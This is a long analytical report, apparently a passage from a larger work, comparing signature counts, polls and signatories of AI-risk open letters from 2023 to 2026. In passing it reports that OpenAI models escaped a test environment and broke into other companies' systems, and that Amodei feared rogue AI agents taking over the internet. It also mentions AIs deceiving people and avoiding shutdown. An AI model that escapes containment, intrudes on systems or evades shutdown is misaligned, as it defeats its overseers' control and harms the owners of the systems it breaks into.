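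Some employees of these companies signed anyway. TIME named one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, as a signatory on the day of the launch. By the end of October, the Future of Life Institute could also cite signatures from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### From 700 names to 134,015

The statement came out with between 700 and 850 signatories, whom the organisers had recruited in advance. TIME and AFP both reported more than 700. The closest equivalents are the 1,125 names on the pause letter and the 376 on the extinction statement, so by this measure the 2025 statement started smaller than the pause letter.

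Reports from the next day or so give very different numbers of signatories. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), which Fortune published before 9 a.m. New York time on the first day, reported more than 1,000. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. The institute itself claimed more than 15,000 later on the first day, but a blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), gave the count as 3,193 at noon on 23 October.

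As with the pause letter, some reports may have counted the names on display and others the forms submitted, or the blogger may have copied an old figure.

Later signature counts agree much more closely. The conservative youth group Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures within days. A month later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the organisers celebrated passing 120,000 signatures.

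| Date | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | More than 700 | TIME, AFP |
| 22 October, later that day | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | 32,214 | thezvi |
| About 29 October | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About 31 October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Late November | More than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute |
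| March 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |

One rough outside check is Manifold's prediction market *How many total signatures will the "Statement on Superintelligence" have by Halloween*, where users bet on what the counter would show at the end of October. It settled on a total between 30,000 and 99,999.

The institute has probably stopped updating the counter, since a live one would almost certainly have gained at least a few names between March and August 2026. The statement's own page still gave a total of 71,390 in July 2026. This is about half the counter's total, and a real drop of that size could not have gone unnoticed. The figure falls between the totals for late October and late November, so it is probably left over from early November. Less plausibly, the two counters apply different checks.

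If the count of 134,015 signatures was current in March, the statement gained about 3,200 a day in its first five weeks and about 120 a day over the next four months. If the counter had stopped updating by then, the later pace is unknown.

More than half of the signatures came after October. This is unusual, since most successful petitions succeed through an early burst of signatures, and continued promotion is a likely explanation. The Future of Life Institute repeated its newsletter appeal for signatures in November and offered supporters a sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, with ready-made social media posts and a template where organisations could add their logos.

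People could also sign through Ekō, a campaign group with its own copy of the petition. On launch day, plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that this route seemed to involve less checking and that its signatures were added to the main total. Ekō accounted for 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures, too few to change the total much.

The final count is a little over four times the pause letter's 31,810. The gap in support could be smaller, because the organisers seem to have thrown out many of the forms in 2023. The ratio falls to less than three if the pause letter is counted at the 50,000 signatures that the MIT students reported.

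### What the poll asked

The institute also commissioned a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), to show that the public agreed with the signatories. The consultancy surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

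The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about 64 percent of respondents thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Some 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5 percent what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

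The 64 percent combines two different groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI and 34 percent would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The first group wanted a stricter ban than the one in the statement. The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

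The 5 percent figure is more misleading. It covers only people who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette put 16 percent of adults in a wider group that also included people happy with development "through normal business processes", which arguably better describes the status quo. Another 16 percent had ambiguous views. Tegmark counted all of these people, apart from the 5 percent, as opponents of a race when he claimed in the launch announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

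Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but it also said that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks. Respondents then rated possible benefits, such as ending disease, and possible risks, including human extinction. If the questions came in the same order as the published results, people gave their overall opinion just after thinking about extinction, which may have made some of them more cautious.

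Some answers also suggest that people agreed with whatever the survey proposed. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

Bryson Gillette emphasises that better-informed people were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest. But the test gave points for knowing that AI systems can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured how much alarming news about AI people had read.

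Even with these problems, a majority of 64 percent is unlikely to be an artefact. The poll is also much better evidence of public opinion than the signature count. If 64 percent of American adults held this view, that would be about 170 million people, and fewer than one in a thousand of them signed the statement, even if every signatory was American. A single survey can't show a change in opinion. The institute believed this was the first large public survey on this exact subject, so there was no result from 2023 to compare it with.

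### Could anyone enforce it?

According to thezvi, the policy analyst Dean Ball thought the statement was counterproductive and silly. He argued that someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it. That would require a global body with the power to stop everyone, which he thought also looked very bad. He said any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

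The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare what they want before working out how to achieve it. thezvi added that Ball's own position amounted to building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that a statement saying so wouldn't feel nice to sign either. Another respondent pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central world power.

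Ball replied that he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban, but he objected to the condition about safety. He couldn't see how researchers could gather evidence for safety if the ban stopped much of their existing work. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and had assumed that the organisers added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

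The organisers also gave several definitions of superintelligence. The preamble describes it as AI that can outperform everyone "on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the launch announcement refers only to "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at two-thirds of such tasks would fit the second definition but not the first. Tegmark answered objections about definitions by arguing that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. He has a point, since an inspector can check a worker's age, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

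*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses a broader definition. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating. Krishnan was exaggerating when he called the statement a demand to stop AI, but this bill would stop much more than superintelligence.

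The most detailed published plan for a prohibition goes further still. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the statement and describe what such a ban could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their plan starts with an agreement between the United States and China, who would then bring in or put pressure on everyone else. It has three main parts:

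- Governments would limit the computation developers may use to train a model. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone.
- Member countries would track AI chips from the factory onwards and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
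- Governments would restrict research that makes training more efficient, because better methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the computing limit.

Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the computation this plan would allow. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They accept that the plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

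A ban of this kind would restrict far more than thezvi's reading of the statement suggests. Because the threshold for superintelligence is unknown, companies would have to stop well short of it to avoid crossing it, and that means halting work they are doing now. The statement's signatories didn't have to choose between the mild version of the ban and the severe one, so there is no way to know how many would support each.

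Other supporters of a ban have focused on whether countries would agree to one. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, cites the ozone hole as a global threat that countries stopped by acting together. Browne (2026) argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The weak point of this argument is the phrase "nobody can control", since a government that expects to control its own superintelligence has an obvious interest in building it first.

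Another question is who would decide that the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. The poll offers a partial answer, since respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. One reader of thezvi's blog doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met those conditions. But the poll suggests that public support is possible. If the 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe joined everyone who wasn't opposed in the first place, they would make up about two-thirds of adults. For people who find an open-ended ban unrealistic, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

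### The months after the launch

The signature count kept growing in November 2025, although officials in Washington had already dismissed the concern. After the release of GPT-5 in August, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Krishnan called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete.

Most of the people Garrison Lovely interviewed for that article, including some prominent campaigners, thought dangerous systems were a little further off than they had believed a year earlier. Jeffrey Ladish, who had supported the statement, said, "Thank God we have more time". By contrast, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had told TIME at the launch that superintelligence could be only one or two years away. Either view can support the ban, so people who expected to wait longer had no reason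 to withdraw their signatures.

The organisers' December newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), led with state legislation and a safety scorecard for AI companies, and didn't mention the statement.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, two of the chief executives missing from the list discussed slowing AI development. Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause on advanced AI if every other country and company paused too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026). Dario Amodei said that Anthropic couldn't slow down because its competitors were racing ahead and nobody could enforce an agreement. Aguirre suggested assurance contracts, in which each company promises to stop only if enough others make the same promise. Hassabis's condition was very close to that, so his absence from the list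 didn't mean that he opposed every halt.

The introduction to a March 2026 Canadian podcast, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), recalls "more than 30,000 experts" demanding a pause and says that since then "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Many of the 30,000 were not experts. The introduction leaves out the superintelligence statement, which was five months old and had four times as many signatures. Nearly nine-tenths of those signatures had arrived by the end of November, which makes the growing count easier to reconcile with the claim that discussion had stopped.

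## The statements of 2026 and the return of company insiders

By the end of 2025, company leaders seemed to have dropped out of collective warnings about AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, for which the organisers had recruited politicians, clergy and celebrities. Until the summer of 2026, most of that year's statements also came from outsiders, as would be expected if concern had moved from the people building AI to people outside the industry. In July, however, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed their own statement.

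### Unions, economists and the Vatican

The Future of Life Institute (2026) announced the first large statement of the year on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles on topics from chatbots for children to off-switches for powerful systems, and one repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence almost word for word. It lists 908 people and 313 organisations as supporters. Several of the best-known signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, had also signed in October. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, was a less expected signatory.

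The number of worried people is hard to estimate from a count of 313 organisations. A union federation may have millions of members, but its leaders decide what it endorses, and they may attach conditions. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the declaration's principles and added eight demands of its own, mostly about workers' rights.

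In a poll the organisers published with the declaration, 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. In the October poll, 64 percent had wanted a similar restriction or a permanent ban. But that poll used different wording and covered all adults, so the increase isn't evidence that the public had become more worried.

On 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives published a short warning about the economy. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *We Must Act Now* (2026), they wanted governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and 15 Nobel laureates.

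The signatories were particularly worried about jobs, but other economists were less sure. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from a month earlier. Eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain. The survey doesn't contradict the statement, because someone can fear a painful transition without expecting it to end with fewer jobs.

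The Vatican also convened a group of thinkers, including Nobel laureates, who issued a Rome Declaration on AI and human survival. Religion Watch's *On/File* quotes one of them, the physicist Brian Schmidt, on the advantage of the venue: "I might reach a million people. But the Pope can reach 2 billion."

### A staff letter without the employers' blessing

Employees of AI companies had started signing open letters again in February, over military use of their models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the same terms. In the letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, staff at those two companies urged their leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon's approach worked only "if none of us know where the others stand", according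 to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

Engadget reported over 450 signatures from verified employees, almost 400 of them at Google. About half the signatories were anonymous. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

This letter was about what governments may do with AI, and a person could sign it without worrying that people would lose control of the technology. It is most useful as a comparison for the statement that followed in July, because it shows how many employees would sign something their employers hadn't approved.

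### The means to slow down

Pacing the Frontier appeared on 28 July 2026. According to Notebookcheck, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (formerly the youth campaign Encode Justice) organised it.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation might build the next one faster than people could. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities would outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

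Asking for these tools is different from asking for a pause. In July 2026, a company that wanted to slow down had no reliable way to check that its competitors were doing the same, so slowing down alone would probably have given them the lead. The statement doesn't describe the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and the same rules for everyone. Governments could build all of that and never use it, so people who want AI to advance at full speed for another five years can support the request, as can people who would stop tomorrow.

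Signatories held both kinds of views. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the superintelligence statement, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, in the near future. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, told followers who favour rapid progress, "I will fight to ensure we don't pause forever", according to thezvi.

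The signatories had not settled what pacing would involve. A week after the launch, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined it in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. They had spent most of a week working out proposals for American regulation, which they thought could come first and later expand into an international agreement.

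### How many signed, and out of how many

The statement had 1,134 signatories late on launch day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. akrolsmir's copy of the list has the same total, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The count had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the statement the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. In early October Team Human was still citing "more than 1,300", so probably few people joined after the first week.

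By the end of the first day, 1,134 of the 1,324 signatories, or about 86 percent, had signed. The organisers had presumably collected signatures inside the companies before publishing, since the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines are unlikely to have all signed within a few hours. The first-day count therefore shouldn't be read as a sudden public response.

Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. thezvi noticed only one conspicuous absence among the companies, Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

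Andrew Trask's tally, made on the evening of the launch, divides the number of signatories at each company by its staff total on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The signatory figures are fairly reliable. Trask got them by searching the web page for company names, which can count a person twice, but akrolsmir's figures from the same day are only 8 to 20 lower for each company.

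The staff totals are much less reliable. They come from LinkedIn, so they can include people who have left but not updated their profiles, and omit staff who have no profile. They also cover every kind of job. A recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic signed, but most of the signatories who gave a job title had technical ones. If half of Anthropic's 5,567 people did non-technical work and none of them had signed, nearly 20 percent of the other half would have signed.

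The figure for Google has the further problem that Trask apparently compared signatories from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. Most of the signatories listed their employer simply as Google, and at least one works on media and entertainment for Google Cloud, but 10,219 is far too low to be Google's entire workforce. If Trask did mix the two groups, the true share at DeepMind is lower than 1.9 percent, and the share at Google as a whole is a small fraction of that.

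These percentages don't measure how many staff were worried. Nobody asked the other 90 percent of Anthropic's employees, and some may not have seen the statement before it came out. The ranking of the three companies is more reliable than the percentages, because only very large errors in the LinkedIn totals would reverse it.

### Why so many signed in 2026

The last comparable statement, which supported California's SB 1047 in September 2024, had about 120 signatories from the same industry. Pacing the Frontier launched with more than nine times as many. The companies grew a lot in between, which accounts for some of the increase, but at least four other explanations are plausible.

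AI had come much closer to doing AI research. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that on 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Some signatories described changing their minds. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder to find. These comments are the best evidence that some of the concern was new. But only 76 signatories left comments on the statement's website, and those whose views had recently changed may have been more likely to do so.

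On 21 July, a week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Nolan thinks this caused widespread alarm inside the companies, and it very likely persuaded some people to sign. It is less likely to have prompted the statement itself, because a week is very little time to draft a text, discuss it with OpenAI and recruit senior staff from several competitors, and the text is about automated research rather than security failures.

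The demand was also milder than in earlier letters. This mattered to Dean Ball, who had criticised the superintelligence statement in October 2025. By July he was working for OpenAI, and he signed Pacing the Frontier. He still didn't know whether it would ever be necessary to slow down, but he thought it would be "negligent" not to have a plan. McCoy called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". If others felt the same way, it was signed by people who had been somewhat worried for years but had never liked the proposed remedies.

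Finally, employers approved of the statement. Altman told reporters the day after the launch that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. OpenAI officially stated that AI development might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed. An employee of either company therefore took little risk by signing. But the companies endorsed the statement only after it went live, so most of the first 1,134 signatories had to guess how their employers would react, though this must have been easy at Anthropic.

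The anonymous signatures fit this explanation. About half of the people who signed the February letter withheld their names, as did 6 of the 13 who signed Right to Warn in 2024. Both groups were at odds with their current or former employers. Pacing the Frontier had a smaller share of anonymous signatories, 24 percent.

But company approval can't be the whole explanation. More than 50 OpenAI employees had signed the February letter when Engadget counted, compared with 330 for Pacing the Frontier on its first day, and the company's support might well account for the difference. At Google, almost 400 employees had signed in February, when the company was negotiating with the Pentagon, but only 191 signed in July. Google's staff were willing to sign without permission, and more of them did so over surveillance and weapons than over automated research.

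These explanations are compatible. The milder demand and the employers' approval can explain why people who were already worried signed this statement after avoiding others, but not why senior staff at competing companies wanted such a statement in the summer of 2026, or why two of the companies were willing to support it. Faster progress explains that better. Nobody offered the 1,134 signatories the same text a year earlier, so there is no way to know how many would have signed it then.

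### The rival letter on open models

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter companies published four days before Pacing the Frontier, instead defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to Willison, Microsoft coordinated the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. They argued that attackers can breach closed models too, that outsiders can't examine such models for faults, and that relying on a few providers creates a few points of failure. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

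Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Three days later it published its own position, denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models but calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation "operations". OpenAI signed the letter and then endorsed Pacing the Frontier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to be on both sides.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because the open-weights letter was about who should have access to models, while Pacing the Frontier was about how fast companies should develop new ones. In practice, the pace is harder to control if powerful models are public, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The open-weights letter is also a poor measure of how many people were unworried, because its signatories were companies, many of which sell or use products that depend on open models, and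 their employees may have disagreed with them.

The statements came in a similar order in 2023, when Mozilla's statement on openness followed the extinction statement by five months. In 2026 the two sides published within a week of each other, while the Trump administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. The pending policy decision probably explains that timing better than any change in how worried people were.

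### The chief executives in September

In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had already signed Pacing the Frontier. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same since 2023. But Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024.

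Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the attention. Opposition to data centres had by then turned many Americans against the industry, making them more receptive to the warning. An availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, may also have contributed. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Under either explanation, the attention is better evidence about the audience than about any new discovery inside Anthropic.

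On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly. His proposal went further than Pacing the Frontier because he wanted to slow down immediately. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

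Most of the four had expressed similar views before. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too, and Altman had talked in July about the need to pace development. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter. Amodei had warned about AI for years. In January he had said that Anthropic couldn't slow down, but he now wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that preventing harm also required slower progress, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

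The leaders also had reasons besides worry to support a slowdown, which might help their companies avoid harsher rules. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

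Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test, since a promise to slow down when everyone else does requires nothing of a company until they do. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same. Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones. But OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its new Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and Altman said the July incident had forced the company to pause its own training. Those decisions delayed OpenAI's own work, so they are better evidence of concern than a post on social media. By 16 September others in the industry were openly disagreeing about a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

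### A mass pledge for the autumn

Campaigners used the insiders' statements to recruit the public. Team Human's pledge calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the pledge to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. To persuade visitors to sign, the campaign tells them that the heads of the four leading AI companies want a slowdown and that more than 1,300 employees have asked governments to make one possible. This slightly overstates the employees' request, which was for the means to slow down.

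The video creators who lead the campaign gave different reasons for signing. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines mentioned the July incident, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. Their signatures may show that concern about AI had spread to new people, or that organisers had finally asked them. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that AI safety groups were approaching science educators and other creators, and sometimes paying for videos. The British nonprofit ControlAI had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with a creator.

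## Signatories compared across the statements

The four main statements since 2023 had different rules about who could sign, and this affects their totals more than anything else. The table gives each statement's count at launch and the latest count with a known date.

| Statement | Published | Demand | Who could sign | Launch count | Latest dated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 28 March 2023 | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | Anyone | 1,125 | 31,810 (August 2026) |
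| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | No action, only priority for the risk | Anyone could apply, but the organisers chose whom to list | 376 | About 690 (October 2024) |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | A ban until superintelligence is safe and the public agrees | Anyone | 700 to 850 | 134,015 (August 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 | 1,324 (2 August 2026) |

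### One order at launch, another later

At launch, Pacing the Frontier had the most signatories, just ahead of the pause letter. The superintelligence statement was third, even using the higher figure of more than 800 from The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). In the latest counts, the superintelligence statement is first by a wide margin, followed by the pause letter and then Pacing the Frontier. The extinction statement is last in both rankings.

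Between launch and the latest count, the number of signatories grew by a factor of between 158 and 191 for the superintelligence statement, 28 for the pause letter, 1.8 for the extinction statement and 1.2 for Pacing the Frontier. Pacing the Frontier had up to 1.6 times as many signatories as the superintelligence statement at launch, but only about a hundredth as many in the latest counts.

That reversal is very weak evidence about concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 26,259 staff between them, by Andrew Trask's tally. If all of them had signed Pacing the Frontier, it would still have had fewer signatures than the pause letter.

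Launch counts mostly reflect how much recruiting the organisers had done before publishing, so they aren't a fairer measure of concern. The difference of nine names between Pacing the Frontier and the pause letter is not evidence of a difference in concern.

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement have the most comparable totals, since the Future of Life Institute ran both and let anyone sign. The superintelligence statement's final count is 4.2 times as high, but the gap is smaller when the two are compared at similar times after launch. In the first week, the pause letter received more than 30,000 forms and the superintelligence statement more than 50,000 signatures, about 1.7 times as many. The pause letter then reached 50,000 in just under two months, while the superintelligence statement passed 120,000 in about five weeks.

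The superintelligence statement is ahead on each of these measures, so more people very probably signed it. It doesn't follow that more people were worried, since the institute may have reached a larger audience.

### Who signed, by occupation

Nobody seems to have published a count of signatories by occupation across all four lists, or of people who signed more than one statement. The organisers' labels are too rough to support such a count, so the next table gives examples without proportions.

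| Group | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Jakub Pachocki, Chris Olah |
| AI company leaders | Heads of start-ups | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei | Peng Zhang of Z.ai | Amodei, Jack Clark |
| AI company staff | DeepMind engineers | Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Leo Gao of OpenAI | Nearly the whole list |
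| Other scientists | Peter Reiner (psychiatry) | Martin Rees (physics), Alan Robock (climate) | Frank Wilczek and John Mather (physics) | Not eligible |
| Politicians and officials | Andrew Yang | Ted Lieu, Kersti Kaljulaid | Susan Rice, Mary Robinson | Not eligible |
| Religious figures | None reported | None prominent | Paolo Benanti, Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim | Not eligible |
| Entertainers | None reported, apart from a forged Ja Rule | Grimes, Ramy Youssef | Stephen Fry, will.i.am | Not eligible |

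Some of the pause letter's entries come from Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, which also mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That is probably right, but much of this breadth was already there in 2023, when the signatories of the center's own statement included a sitting US congressman, a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal and an actor. The new groups in 2025 were clergy and prominent supporters of Donald Trump. The change from scientists to public figures was therefore smaller than the launch publicity suggested.

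Pacing the Frontier excluded everyone outside the industry, which is the only reason it looks like a move in the opposite direction. It also represented the industry unevenly. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 1,116 of the 1,134 signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which leaves 18 for all other eligible companies combined, including Microsoft and Amazon.

Meta's presence is one of the clearer changes. None of the company's leaders had signed the extinction statement, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out, but 62 Meta employees signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day, including Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research. Song had already signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley, so Meta's list could add her name without anyone there becoming more concerned.

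At least 15 people, including Song, signed both the extinction statement and Pacing the Frontier, based on matching names in the two public lists. Anca Dragan, like Song, was a Berkeley professor in 2023. By 2026 she ran AI safety and alignment at Google, while Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. A count by occupation would record Song and Dragan as academics on the first list and company insiders on the second, so concern would appear to have moved from universities to companies even though the same two people signed both statements.

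### Twelve signing records

Tracing individuals avoids this problem. The table tracks twelve prominent people across the four statements. A dash means that neither press reports nor the prominent names on the list show a signature, but the person could still appear elsewhere on a list of thousands.

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing the Frontier |
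|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No | No | – |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | No | – |
| Demis Hassabis | – | Yes | No | – |
| Dario Amodei | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| John Schulman | – | Yes | – | Yes |
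| Dawn Song | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Shane Legg | – | Yes | – | Reported |
| Ilya Sutskever | – | Yes | – | Reported |

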